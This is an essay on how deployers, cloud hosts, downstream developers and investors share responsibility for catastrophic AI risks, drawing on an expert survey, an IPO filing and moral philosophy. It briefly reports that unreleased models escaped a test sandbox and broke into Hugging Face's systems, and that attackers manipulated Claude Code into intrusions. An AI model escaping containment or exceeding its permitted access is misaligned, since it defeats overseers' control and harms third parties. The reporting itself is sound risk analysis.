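# What deployers and investors owe for extreme AI risks

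## Who stands between a frontier model and the people it could harm?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. They learn patterns from very large amounts of data and can write text and software, analyse documents and, increasingly, carry out computer tasks with little supervision. A few companies, called frontier developers, train them. OpenAI makes the GPT models, Anthropic makes Claude and Google makes Gemini. But many people use a model through a bank's chat window or hospital software, and the company that put it there often did not train it.

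Some developers warn that their own products could do enormous damage. In its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Governments and developers are the obvious parties to ask for protection, but the other companies that pay for the models, run them and sell access to them could each, in principle, help reduce the danger.

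### From funding to use

Researchers call these companies the AI supply chain, although it looks more like a web. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) identifies about 9,700 organisations, using a language model to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents, mostly news articles, press releases and company blogs. The path of one model, Claude, shows where the main organisations are involved.

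The first group is investors, meaning anyone who supplies capital to an AI company, whether a venture fund, a lender, a pension fund or a member of the public with a single share. Developers need the money because their costs run ahead of sales. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic had revenue of $4.59 billion in 2025 and an operating loss of $8.06 billion. Investors accept such losses because the gains can be very large. The venture fund Menlo Ventures has invested about $1 billion in Anthropic since 2023, and Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* put the value of the fund's stake at $14 billion shortly before the listing.

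The developer uses that money to buy computing power, train the model and test it, and then decides whether to release it. The developer also shapes the model's built-in behaviour, such as which requests the model refuses, and controls the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

The next party is the host, a cloud platform that serves a developer's model to customers or supplies the computing power. Nearly all AI deployments depend on platforms such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, according to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of who holds a stake in AI supply chains. A company with an account on one of these platforms can buy Claude through it. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that such sales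 made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023.

A downstream developer is a company that modifies another company's model, for instance by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller set of data) or building tools around it. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) give Meditron, a medical adaptation of Meta's Llama model, as one example in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*. They argue that the original developers lack both the capacity and the specialist knowledge to adapt their models to every field, so downstream developers deliver much of the benefit.

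The last party is the deployer, a company that runs another company's model in its own product or operations without materially changing it. The deployer chooses the users and the task, and decides which files and tools the model can reach and whether a person checks the output before it takes effect.

The line between deployer and downstream developer is not sharp. A company that lets a model read its calendar has hardly changed the model. Williams and colleagues count writing a program that lets the model plan and act on its own as a modification, even if the weights are unchanged. They exclude firms that use a model as it comes. Statutes draw the line differently. The EU's AI Act, for example, counts any body that uses an AI system under its authority as a deployer.

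One company can hold several of these roles at once. Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, runs OpenAI's models in its own products and sells cloud services to OpenAI, which has committed to buy a further $250 billion worth. Cen and colleagues have data linking the two companies in 48 months, and found public reports of an investment tie in each of those months. A strategic investor is one that also sells to, buys from or distributes the products of the company it funds.

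Anthropic has three of these. Its filing describes the big cloud companies as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". The table lists the ties, using spending commitments reported by Hindustan Times. Press accounts of the filing differ on how much Amazon has invested, with Hindustan Times reporting about $18 billion and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* reporting $13 billion.

| Company | Money in Anthropic | Where it sells Claude | What Anthropic must spend with it |
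|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $13 billion to $18 billion since 2023 | Amazon Bedrock | $110 billion through 2036 |
| Google | Its parent, Alphabet, leads a $26 billion private share sale | Google Cloud | At least $114.5 billion through 2033 |
| Microsoft | An investor | Microsoft Azure | $44.9 billion |

Anthropic owes these sums whether or not it uses the computing power. When Claude sells well, Amazon gains as a shareholder in Anthropic, as a supplier of computing power and as a seller of Claude. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon booked $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on its Anthropic holdings in the first quarter of 2026.

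### How a model could cause extreme harm

ISO 31000, a general management standard, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while ISO/IEC Guide 51, a safety standard, defines it as the probability and severity of harm to people. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) prefer the safety definition for frontier AI in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. The choice matters for deployers and investors because a company can manage the risk to its own objectives well and still leave people outside it exposed to harm.

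Extreme risk is the chance of catastrophic harm to people, such as mass death or losses of hundreds of billions of dollars. There is no agreed threshold. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 experts, counted a harm as catastrophic if it killed more than 1 million people, cost more than $100 billion or did civilisation-scale damage that is harder to quantify, such as a global collapse of democracy. The financial threshold is less demanding than the death threshold, since the minimum Anthropic must pay Google is already more than $100 billion.

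Misuse is harm that a person causes deliberately with an AI system. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that had manipulated Claude Code, its programming tool, to try to break into roughly 30 targets around the world. A limited number of the intrusions succeeded, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The damage was far from catastrophic, but people worry that the same method could be used against a power grid, or that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic also concedes that its checks on customers vary by sales channel, so a host or deployer may be better placed than the developer to know who is using the model.

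Loss of control is harm from an AI system that acts against its operators' intentions and that they cannot readily stop. The nearest example so far came in July 2026, when unreleased OpenAI models escaped a sealed test environment, exploited a previously unknown software flaw and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Cen and colleagues found 35 documents about the incident, from 18 publishers. No deployer was involved because the developer was still testing the models, so a precaution such as checking customers would not have helped. Deployers become involved later, once they connect a released model to email, payments or laboratory equipment and let it act.

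The remaining route is the failure of systems on which many institutions depend, which can happen without anyone intending harm or a model disobeying. Financial Express reports that more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026. Anthropic warns investors that its other facilities might not be able to make up for the loss or long outage of a large data centre, according to the Greek news site Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*. Such an outage could stop work at thousands of companies at once. A hidden fault in one widely used model could cause similar disruption less noticeably, because every customer would inherit the fault.

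The harm from an outage would depend on how many of those customers could carry on without the model. The revenue figure is weak evidence of that, because $100,000 is a small sum to a Fortune 500 company. An outage becomes an extreme risk only if hospitals, banks or utilities come to rely on a few models for things they can no longer do by other means. Business ties are concentrated, with the best-connected tenth of companies accounting for about 80% of them in the data that Cen and colleagues collected. But those data count reported relationships from a search that began with 36 model makers, so they measure prominence better than dependence.

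### A hypothetical case

Suppose a biotechnology software firm sells university and company laboratories a program for planning experiments. A frontier model in the program answers researchers' questions, searches the scientific literature and drafts orders for materials. The firm did not train or alter the model. It rents access through a cloud host, which runs the model on its own machines and bills the firm for its use. The firm is a deployer, but it would become a downstream developer if it trained the model further on its own laboratory records.

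Two investors own shares in the developer. A venture fund bought in early and has a seat on the board, so one of its partners hears the executives' reports and votes on large decisions. An index fund buys shares in every company on a published list, in set proportions, so it owns shares in the developer without its managers having made any judgement about it.

The obvious danger is that a customer might misuse the program to work towards a dangerous pathogen. The model might also place an order that nobody asked for, or the host might fail and leave several hundred laboratories without their planning software.

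Among real investors, the bigger and earlier backer does not always have the stronger voice, contrary to what the two funds suggest. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), each share that the public can buy carries one vote, while the class issued mainly to strategic partners carries none. An index fund that bought on the first day of trading would have more votes than Amazon, which has invested billions and, according to NDTV Profit, has neither a board seat nor a board observer.

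### What it means to be responsible

The biotechnology firm can be responsible in more than one sense. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to prevent a harm that has not happened. For example, the firm may have a duty to check who its customers are before giving them access, and it would have that duty even if no one ever tried to make a pathogen. Backward-looking responsibility is blame or liability for a harm that has already happened.

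Officials, companies and academics at a roundtable in Singapore made much the same distinction. Norhashim's *AI Governance Roundtable #1* records that participants wanted a way to allocate responsibility after an incident, but also suggested continuing supervision through monitoring, audits and recalls. For extreme risks, forward-looking responsibility matters most, because assigning blame after a million deaths does little for the victims. The expert survey by Saeri and colleagues also leans towards this forward-looking sense, defining responsibility in terms of capability, obligation and causal influence. Backward-looking responsibility can still help prevent harm, because a company that expects blame or a lawsuit has a reason to take care.

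Legal liability is narrower than either. A company is liable when the law of a particular place allows a court to order it to pay or a regulator to punish it. Some laws make a company pay for harm even if it took every reasonable care. A company can also behave disgracefully without breaking any rule that applies to it. Even if the index fund owed the victims nothing in court, it might still have been wrong not to ask the developer harder questions.

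None of this says how much to ask of each company. Three comparisons help: incentive, visibility and ability to mitigate.

Developers and deployers each have an incentive to leave the risk to the other. Norhashim writes that developers want to sell their models without much liability for what deployers do with them, while deployers want new markets without responsibility for things outside their control.

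Visibility is what a company can know. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a study of the EU's AI Act, points out that a developer generally knows more about the model, while a deployer knows more about where and how people use it. The biotechnology firm may know that a customer is a well-known university. The developer may have learned from unpublished tests how much information about viruses the model can provide. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) compares hosts, which provide computing power, with banks that must know their customers, because each host serves many AI firms and can identify those whose use is unusually large.

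Ability to mitigate means what a company can do to make the harm less likely or less severe. The developer can retrain the model, the host can close an account, the biotechnology firm can stop the model from drafting orders, and the venture fund can object at a board meeting. But a company may not know enough to use these abilities well. Williams and colleagues cite research in which ordinary fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data accidentally weakened a model's safeguards. The biotechnology firm could make its model more dangerous in this way, and everyone else might find out before it did.

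## How do experts divide responsibility for AI risks?

In a survey published in June 2026, Saeri and colleagues, a team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, asked people who study AI risk to rate how responsible different groups are for those risks. The panel gave the highest scores to companies that build general-purpose models and to governments. Deployers generally scored lower. The researchers did not ask about investors.

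### How the survey worked

The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds. After each round, they see everyone's ratings and reasons and can change their answers. The aim is to clear up disagreements caused by misreading a question and leave the real ones. The rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts finished all three.

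Participants needed either two years of relevant work or three substantial pieces of research on AI risk. Most of those who named their type of employer worked at universities or other research organisations, and only nine worked for a frontier AI company.

The panel considered 24 risks, from discrimination to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Each of the 272 experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

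Four of the risks bear most directly on extreme harm. Dangerous capabilities are a model's abilities to do things like deceive people or help design weapons, whether the harm comes from misuse or accident. The weapons and cyberattacks category covers only deliberate misuse. Misalignment means an AI system acts against the goals of its designers or users. Competitive dynamics means a race that pushes developers or states to release unsafe systems. The table gives the panel's average estimates of the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030.

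| Risk | Experts who claimed expertise | Chance with no new precautions | Chance with cost-effective precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21% | 12% |
| Misalignment | 125 | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 7% |

These percentages record what people believed. The researchers warn that specialists often give higher odds of disaster than forecasters with good track records do.

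In MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts then scored seven kinds of actor for each risk: general-purpose developers, specialised developers, deployers, infrastructure providers, governance actors, users and affected stakeholders. Infrastructure providers include companies that supply hosting or data. Governance actors are governments, regulators and bodies that write standards. Affected stakeholders are people whom AI affects indirectly, such as someone whose loan application a bank's system rejects.

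The scale ran from 1, "not at all responsible", to 5, "primarily responsible". Each score had to combine obligation (how far the actor should take the lead), capability (whether it has the skills and resources) and causal influence (how much it contributes to the harm).

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their responsibility ratings did not separate who could act, who should act and whose action would make the difference. Two experts could therefore give the same rating for different reasons. One might give the biotechnology firm in the hypothetical case a 3 because it has a strong duty to screen customers but lacks the knowledge to judge a dangerous experiment. Another might give it a 3 because they think it has plenty of knowledge but contributes little to the danger. The first expert would want the developer to help the firm, while the second might want to leave the firm alone.

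The ratings of governments have the same problem. One panellist rated governments "minimally responsible" for fraud, arguing that judges are not responsible for the crimes they try. Another, writing about systems that work badly for some groups, raised governments' score because only governments can set and enforce binding standards. The two panellists could still agree entirely on what governments ought to do.

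Experts scored each actor separately rather than dividing a fixed total among them. An expert could call both the developer and the government "primarily responsible" for the same risk, and giving a deployer a 4 did not lower anyone else's score. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Responsibility* charts the scores and suggests that they can help organisations understand their role in managing risk. A bank could learn from the chart that experts expect something of it, but not what specific steps to take.

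### Who scored high and who scored low

Experts gave general-purpose developers a median responsibility score of 4 or 5 for nearly all 24 risks. Governance actors also received a median of 4 or 5 for most risks. Affected stakeholders mostly received 2 or 3, and one expert argued that giving them more responsibility would misplace accountability, since they have little power over the systems that harm them.

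The results are less clear for everyone in between. Saeri and colleagues write that deployers, infrastructure providers and users bear moderate to high responsibility across many risks. Elsewhere they describe infrastructure providers' responsibility as comparatively low and users' as moderate at most. The statements about infrastructure providers may be compatible, since a 3 is moderate but still lower than a developer's 5. But the statements about users contradict each other, because responsibility that is moderate at most cannot also be high. The panel clearly thinks deployers have some responsibility, but it would be unwise to claim much more precision than that.

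The experts also rated each actor's vulnerability, meaning how exposed it is to a risk and how badly it would suffer. Users and affected stakeholders received a 4 or 5 on nearly every risk, while infrastructure providers received a 2 on most. The MIT AI Risk Initiative calls the mismatch between vulnerability and responsibility a "responsibility gap". Aviation has a similar gap, since passengers die in plane crashes but engineers and regulators are responsible for preventing them. Compulsory standards, enforcement and the threat of lawsuits give the engineers a reason to do that job well, and the researchers argue that AI has few such mechanisms so far. The gap looks widest for infrastructure providers. If the panel is right, they are not very vulnerable to most AI risks, and not much is expected of them in preventing those risks.

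### What the experts said about deployers

For each risk, the researchers published three to five written comments, picked partly for reflecting a common view. Readers cannot tell from the comments how many people agreed with each one, but they can see what the argument was about.

An expert on weapons and cyberattacks made the best case for putting deployers first, arguing that responsibility should fall on those who control the systems under attack and can repair them. Deployers hold the access keys, run the networks and respond when something goes wrong, so the expert rated them primarily responsible. The expert rated general-purpose developers and infrastructure providers one level lower.

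This argument is about defence, though. A hospital that secures its network limits the damage from an attack, whichever model the attacker used. That does not mean the hospital, as a customer of one developer, could have stopped the attacker from getting help from a model somewhere else.

Experts made a similar case for less extreme harms. One with experience at a deployer argued that deployers should be responsible for privacy because they decide what data to collect, what to send to the model and how long to keep it. Another, commenting on unreliable systems, said the deployer is responsible for matching the system to the job, but added that developers fail to explain clearly what their models can and cannot do. A third pointed out that a company can buy a model with effective safeguards against over-reliance and then ignore them, and may have good commercial reasons to do so.

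The published comments on dangerous capabilities, misalignment and competitive dynamics contain no comparable argument for holding deployers responsible. One expert thought that developers of specialised biology models were uniquely able to reduce the danger of biological weapons. Another said that only governance actors could efficiently defuse a race between developers. Experts look to the deployer when harm comes from how an organisation uses a system, and to the model's developer or those who can regulate the developer when it comes from what the model can do.

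One panellist pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic both develop and deploy models. The survey's definition of a deployer covers any organisation that puts an AI system into a product, so OpenAI acts as a deployer when it limits who can use ChatGPT. An expert who gave deployers a high score may have been thinking of OpenAI, or of a hospital that rents a model from OpenAI. The hospital has far less control, so the score may overstate what the panel would expect of the hospital.

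Experts also disagreed about the responsibility of infrastructure providers. One argued that cloud companies decide which models customers can get, what tools for checking them are included, and what those tools cost. This expert said many smaller developers just switch on the bias detector in Microsoft's Azure and trust it to work. Another could not see how to hold a cloud company responsible for anything without giving up its customers' privacy.

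### Defence in depth or an accountability sink

Sharing responsibility among so many parties could be a good thing. Defence in depth, a term from safety engineering, means using several safeguards so that one can fail without disaster. In the biotechnology case, someone who wants to make a pathogen has to get past three safeguards: the developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, the host watches for suspicious accounts and the software firm checks who its customers are.

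But if the software firm assumes that the model will refuse anything dangerous, the developer assumes that the firm has vetted its customers, and the host assumes that both have done their jobs, nobody is checking. Saeri and colleagues, citing Davies's book *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), call this an accountability sink, in which responsibility is shared among so many that no one holds it. The small developers who switch on Azure's detector and think no more about it are a modest example, if the panellist described them correctly.

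A panel could give the three companies the same scores in both versions of the story. The versions differ in whether each company knows which check it has to do and whether anyone would notice if it skipped that check, and a rating of "moderately responsible" doesn't specify either.

Saeri and colleagues think the conditions around AI make the sink more likely. A developer that slows down to make its model safer loses business, while everyone shares the benefit. Economists call this a collective-action problem, because each developer would be better off if all of them took care, but none wants to go first. The same pressure gives developers a reason to lobby for weaker rules or to offer self-regulation in place of law. The two parties with the highest scores could therefore weaken at the same time, when each should be making up for the other's failures. The panel put the chance of catastrophe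 from competitive dynamics and from governance failure at between 14% and 17% each if nothing changes.

The researchers conclude that developers and governments should keep the primary responsibility, while everyone else, including deployers and hosts, adds layers of defence. That seems right but incomplete, because a deployer rushing to get the newest model before its rivals is under much the same pressure as the developer, so its safeguards may fail at the same time as the developer's.

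The researchers also argue that deployers and users would act too late, or on too small a scale, to prevent the most severe harms. They reason that the same model can help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons, so a safeguard in the model works against all of them, for every customer. A deployer's safeguard covers only its own product, so a customer turned away by the biotechnology firm can try another firm.

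This is the researchers' own argument. The experts did not vote on it, and the survey did not ask them which precautions work. The argument is convincing for loss of control during development, as in the Hugging Face break-in. It is less convincing for misuse through a deployer's product, since a firm that checks a customer before opening an account is acting early enough. The point about scale also depends on the deployer. Microsoft and a village clinic both count as deployers, and a precaution that Microsoft built into its office software would reach a great many people.

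### Problems with the survey

The most obvious gap is that the survey's list of actors omits investors. Saeri and colleagues drew the list from American and Australian government standards and refined it through discussion and a pilot test. Amazon and Google fit the list as infrastructure providers, but that category covers the computing power they sell, not the shares they own. The gap matters most for competitive dynamics, because developers race with their investors' money. One panellist came close to the subject, complaining that when cloud companies allocate scarce chips, they favour big customers who are often also their shareholders. We can't infer from the survey whether experts would rate investors' responsibility as a 1 or a 5.

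The panel was also partly self-selected. The researchers invited 826 people directly or on a colleague's recommendation, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others nominated themselves on a public form or came through professional networks. Saeri and colleagues accept that volunteers may worry about AI more than most experts do. This probably raised the estimates of catastrophe. Its effect on how the panel divided responsibility is harder to guess. But the panel had few people from ordinary companies, so its members may have known more about models than about what a bank or a hospital can do with one.

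Commonwealth Bank of Australia also funded the study and reviewed its design, and two of the 188 listed authors work there. Banks are likely deployers of AI and would benefit if experts placed the burden on developers. The researchers state that the bank did not influence how they collected, analysed or interpreted the data, and MIT Sloan stresses that they collected all contributions anonymously. These assurances do not fully cover the design stage, when the researchers chose the actors and decided to use a single score. Still, there is no sign that the bank pushed for either choice, and the moderate to high scores that experts gave deployers do not serve its interests.

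A less visible problem is the rule for consensus. The researchers counted a rating as agreed if at least 90% of experts came within one point of the median and more than 60% chose the median itself (more than 50%, according to their supplement). They report that agreement was strongest at the extremes and weakest in the middle. For vulnerability, for example, 81% of the top ratings reached consensus, compared with 14% of the moderate ones.

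Some of this gap may come from the rule itself. If the median is 5, at least half the experts must have chosen 5, because no higher score is available. That already brings a top rating close to passing the second test. A median of 3 doesn't require such agreement, since the median is also 3 when a fifth of the panel picks each of the five scores. But the 90% test is harder to pass with a median of 5, because "within one point" covers only two scores, compared with three for a median of 3. It is therefore hard to say how much of the gap comes from the rule. Either way, deployers have many middling scores, which are weak evidence of a shared view.

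Saeri and colleagues regard the disagreement about responsibility as largely normative, meaning it is about what ought to be rather than what is. They give the example of whether infrastructure providers should be responsible for harm that arises when many AI systems interact. The answer depends on how much weight one gives to distant causes compared with immediate ones, which more data will not settle.

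Better evidence may still resolve some of the experts' disagreement. Whether a host can detect a dangerous customer is a factual question, and so is how far a deployer's precautions lower a risk. But each expert combined duty, ability and causal influence into one score, so nobody can tell which of these they disagreed about. Evidence might change the mind of an expert who scored deployers low because they seem unable to do much, but not of one who thinks a company owes something for harm done by a product it profits from, however little it could have done to prevent it.

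## Why might a company that did not build the model be responsible?

A company that did not build the model might be responsible because it profited, helped to cause the harm, could have stopped it or knew it was coming. These reasons often apply to different companies.

Suppose a customer of the biotechnology firm in the hypothetical case uses the firm's planning program to make a pathogen that kills thousands of people. Each party could offer a truthful defense. The firm says it understands software and not viruses. The host says it only ran the machines, the venture fund says it only sat on the developer's board, and the index fund says it never made a decision about the developer. The developer says its model refused most of the customer's questions.

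When many people contribute to a decision in many ways, it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in a 1980 essay on public officials. He rejected the shortcuts of blaming whoever is at the top or blaming the organisation as a whole. He preferred to ask whether each person's acts or omissions were a cause of the result, and whether that person acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

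Companies already use confusion about who is responsible in their own defence. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) describes a fine against Spain's national football league over biometric identification in stadiums. The league had allegedly failed to assess the risks to people's data. It contested the fine, arguing that it was not responsible for processing the data.

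### Helping to cause the harm

People are ordinarily responsible for harms they helped cause, but a harm usually has many contributors. If a customer uses a hosted model to make a pathogen, the electricity company that powered the host's machines contributed, and so did whoever taught the customer biology. We therefore need a way to decide which contributions make someone responsible.

*On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), by Chiara Lepora of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières and the philosopher Robert Goodin, offers one way to judge complicity, which means contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. On their account, blame depends on how bad the wrong is, how responsible the contributor is for its own act, how much it contributed, and how far it shared the wrongdoer's purpose.

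The contributor does not have to share that purpose. Lepora and Goodin hold that contributing knowingly is enough, so the venture fund cannot excuse itself by saying that it wanted a profit and never intended a pandemic. According to Joseph Reagle's summary of the book, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, responsibility depends on whether the contributor acted voluntarily, knew that it was contributing and knew that the act was wrong, while the size of the contribution depends partly on how close it was to the harm and whether the contributor could reverse it. A host can withdraw its service on the day it learns of a problem, but a fund cannot take back money that the developer has already spent on training.

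Lepora and Goodin also measure how essential a contribution was, using what they call centrality. They list the possible ways the wrong might happen, weight each by its probability, and calculate what share of the total comes from those in which the contribution is essential. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the developer recklessly releases a dangerous model, including a 0.3% chance that it does so in a way that required the venture fund's early money. The fund's centrality is 0.3 divided by 1, or 0.3. If both chances were a thousand times smaller, its centrality would still be 0.3, so the fund cannot reduce it by arguing that the disaster was improbable.

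*On complicity and compromise: a précis* (2017), Lepora and Goodin's short summary of their book, distinguishes complicity from joint wrongdoing, where every party bears full responsibility, and from involvement that has no causal effect. An index fund that buys its shares from another investor may have no causal effect. Complicity also requires a wrongdoer. If a careful developer's model places a dangerous order that nobody could have foreseen, there may be no wrong for anyone else to be complicit in.

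A complicit company may still be doing the right thing overall. According to the book's description at Schweitzer Online, contributing to a wrong can be right if it is the only way to achieve some greater good. To defend a program that speeds up vaccine research on these grounds, the biotechnology firm would have to show that it could not get the same benefit while checking its customers, which seems unlikely.

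### Ability, benefit and knowledge

Some duties do not depend on having caused the problem. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), the philosopher Peter Singer imagined walking past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. You ought to rescue the child, even though you did not push them in and will ruin your clothes, because you can prevent something very bad while giving up little.

On this view, the host may have a larger duty than its part in the harm suggests, since it can close accounts across many software firms at once. The weakness of this view is that a company can keep its duty small by remaining unable to prevent harm. An index fund with no one on staff who understands AI can truthfully say it could not have judged the developer's safety plans, even though it chose not to hire anyone who could.

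A company that did not build the model might also be responsible because it benefits from it. Daniel Butt argued in *On Benefiting from Injustice* (2007) that people who gain from an injustice can owe something to its victims even if they did nothing to bring it about. This argument needs adjusting for AI, because an investor gains from the activity that creates the risk, usually long before any harm occurs, and not from a harm such as a pandemic. The adjusted argument is that those who profit from a risky activity should help pay to make it safer, because most of the people who might die from it get no share of the profit.

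That seems fair to me as far as it goes, which is mainly to the question of who should pay.

A venture fund with a large gain on its shares could afford to fund safety testing, but it may not know which tests to fund. Many people besides investors also benefit from the model. If it helps laboratories find new medicines, for example, patients benefit too, but few people would ask them to pay for the testing.

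Honest ignorance usually excuses people from blame, but it is a poor excuse for someone who should have found out. In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith discussed a doctor who harms a baby with a treatment, having not read a recent medical journal that showed it to be dangerous. The doctor's fault lies in the earlier failure to read the journal.

Anyone who bought Anthropic's shares after its filing had a written warning of catastrophic risk. They cannot claim ignorance of the general danger, but knowing about it is very different from knowing that a particular model can help with a particular virus. If companies were responsible only for dangers they knew about, they would have a reason not to look. A duty to make reasonable inquiries removes that reason, and most official guidance for companies consists of such inquiries.

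### Taking part in a system

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young thought that focusing on wrongdoers overlooked the pressures they act under. In *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2006), she used the example of clothes made in sweatshops. The factory owner may be guilty of abuse, but the owner is also competing for orders from brands that want low prices so they can compete for shoppers. Punishing one owner does not remove the pressure on factories to keep prices low.

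Under Young's social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to the processes that produce an injustice shares a responsibility to change those processes. This responsibility is forward-looking, so people can have it without being guilty of anything. They can meet it only by acting with others. How much someone should do depends on their power, privilege, interest in change and ability to organise with others.

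The race between AI developers is similar, since investors reward the developers that hurry and customers ask for the newest model. Only this argument gives much reason to hold the index fund responsible, since the fund supports the market as a whole. The comparison is imperfect because Young was writing about injustices that were already happening. A risk of future catastrophe counts as an injustice only if it is unjust to expose people to a serious danger without giving them a say, which is plausible but needs to be argued for.

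Young also wanted to separate this responsibility from blame. In her foreword to Young's *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), Martha Nussbaum objected that someone who keeps failing in a duty to act eventually deserves blame. Her point matters for companies because they could very easily accept a responsibility that nobody could ever blame them for neglecting.

### How the four companies compare

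The table applies each ground to the pathogen case.

| Ground | Biotechnology firm | Cloud host | Venture fund | Index fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal contribution | Its program gave the customer the help | Ran the model | Early money helped to build the developer | Little or none |
| Ability to prevent | Can screen customers and block orders | Can close accounts at many firms | Can object at board meetings | A few votes |
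| Benefit | Fees from laboratories | Fees for use of the model | Possibly a very large gain | A small part of its returns |
| Knowledge | Knows the customer but little about viruses | Knows the account and how heavily it uses the model | Hears the executives' reports | Knows what the developer publishes |
| Complicity | Strong if it ignored warning signs | Strong if it kept serving a suspicious account | Depends on what the board heard | Very weak |
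| Part in the system | Adds to demand for new models | Sells the computing power that the race runs on | Can reward speed or caution | Supports the whole market |

The biotechnology firm bears some responsibility in every row of the table. The venture fund's benefit stands out, so someone who cares mainly about benefit would ask more of the fund than of the firm. Someone who cares mainly about ability would hold the firm and the host responsible, and might ask nothing of either fund.

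The answers also depend on the kind of harm. If the model places an order that nobody asked for, no customer has done anything wrong, and the most likely cause is the firm that connected the model to its ordering system. If the host fails and several hundred laboratories lose their planning software, the host is the obvious cause, but the firm may share responsibility if it promised a backup and never built one.

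### If someone else would have done it anyway

A venture fund can say that a dozen others would have supplied the money, and the biotechnology firm that its customers would have bought a rival's program. William MacAskill took a version of this argument seriously in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014). If someone turns down a job that does harm, another person will usually take it, so the difference the first person makes may be much smaller than the harm the job does.

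How much an investor is excused because its money was replaceable depends on how good the replacement would have been. Another fund might have offered less money, or offered it a year later, and a year can matter if safety research is catching up. The centrality measure accounts for this better than simply saying the money was replaceable, because it counts the possible paths on which nobody else would have invested.

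The argument can also count against the fund that uses it. If the fund says that a more reckless investor would have taken its seat on the board, its defence depends on its being less reckless, so it has to use the seat to press for caution. If it votes exactly as the other investor would have voted, it loses that defence.

Derek Parfit gave a more basic reply in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example, two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if that act alone makes no difference. This reasoning fits investors who have all put money in, but it fits less well when one has invested and the others are still waiting to, because those waiting have not done anything yet.

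Parfit also imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that makes every victim's pain worse by an amount too small to notice. Together they cause agony, and each of them acts wrongly. An index fund therefore cannot excuse its investment just because its holding is very small. It can still argue that its purchases, even added to everyone else's, do not help the developer. Whether they do depends on how share markets work.

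None of these arguments justifies skipping a cheap precaution. Even if a rival would have sold the same program, only the biotechnology firm can check the people who buy from it. Because a customer it turns away may go to that rival, the two firms have reason to agree on the same checks.

### Does sharing a duty weaken it?

Some evidence suggests that people do less when they think others will act. In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students listen over an intercom to what sounded like another student having a seizure. Before the seizure ended, 85% of those who believed they were the only listener went for help, compared with 31% of those who believed four others could also hear it. Companies with contracts and lawyers may behave differently from students in a laboratory, but the accountability sink that worries Saeri and colleagues works in much the same way.

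Singer argued that a person's duty to help does not shrink because many others could help as well. The students mistakenly treated the duty as smaller when more people share it. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose members are mostly rich countries, similarly tells companies in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) that each should do its part and none should shift its responsibility to others.

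Telling people this probably does not change much unless each company also has a specific check to carry out, such as screening customers or reporting unusual use.

### Cause, contribute or directly linked

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, adopted in 2011, apply to businesses of every size. Under them, what a company owes depends on whether it causes a harm, contributes to it or is directly linked to it through a business relationship.

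The OECD uses the same test in its guidelines and sets out how a company should respond in each case. A company that causes a harm should stop it and remedy it. A company that contributes to a harm should stop contributing, remedy its part of the damage and use its influence over business partners, called leverage, to reduce the remaining risk. A company that is only linked to the harm should also use its leverage. According to an OECD leaflet, this applies even if the company contributed nothing.

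A company's contribution to harm has to be substantial to count. OECD guidance gives the example of a company that sells software for monitoring workers, which can flag signs of discontent. One buyer, with a record of unlawful action against unions, uses it to find and dismiss organisers. The seller has contributed to the harm because the intended use was likely to cause it, the product lacked safeguards and the buyer's record was a warning. In a variation, a university obtains the software for research but also secretly uses it to monitor its own staff. Here the seller has not substantially facilitated the harm, because neither the customer nor the stated purpose gave it reason to expect any.

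The biotechnology firm would be contributing to the harm if it sold to a laboratory with a record of illegal pathogen work, but would probably be only linked to the harm if a respected university deceived it. The difference depends heavily on what the firm could reasonably have foreseen, so the test already includes knowledge as a ground for responsibility.

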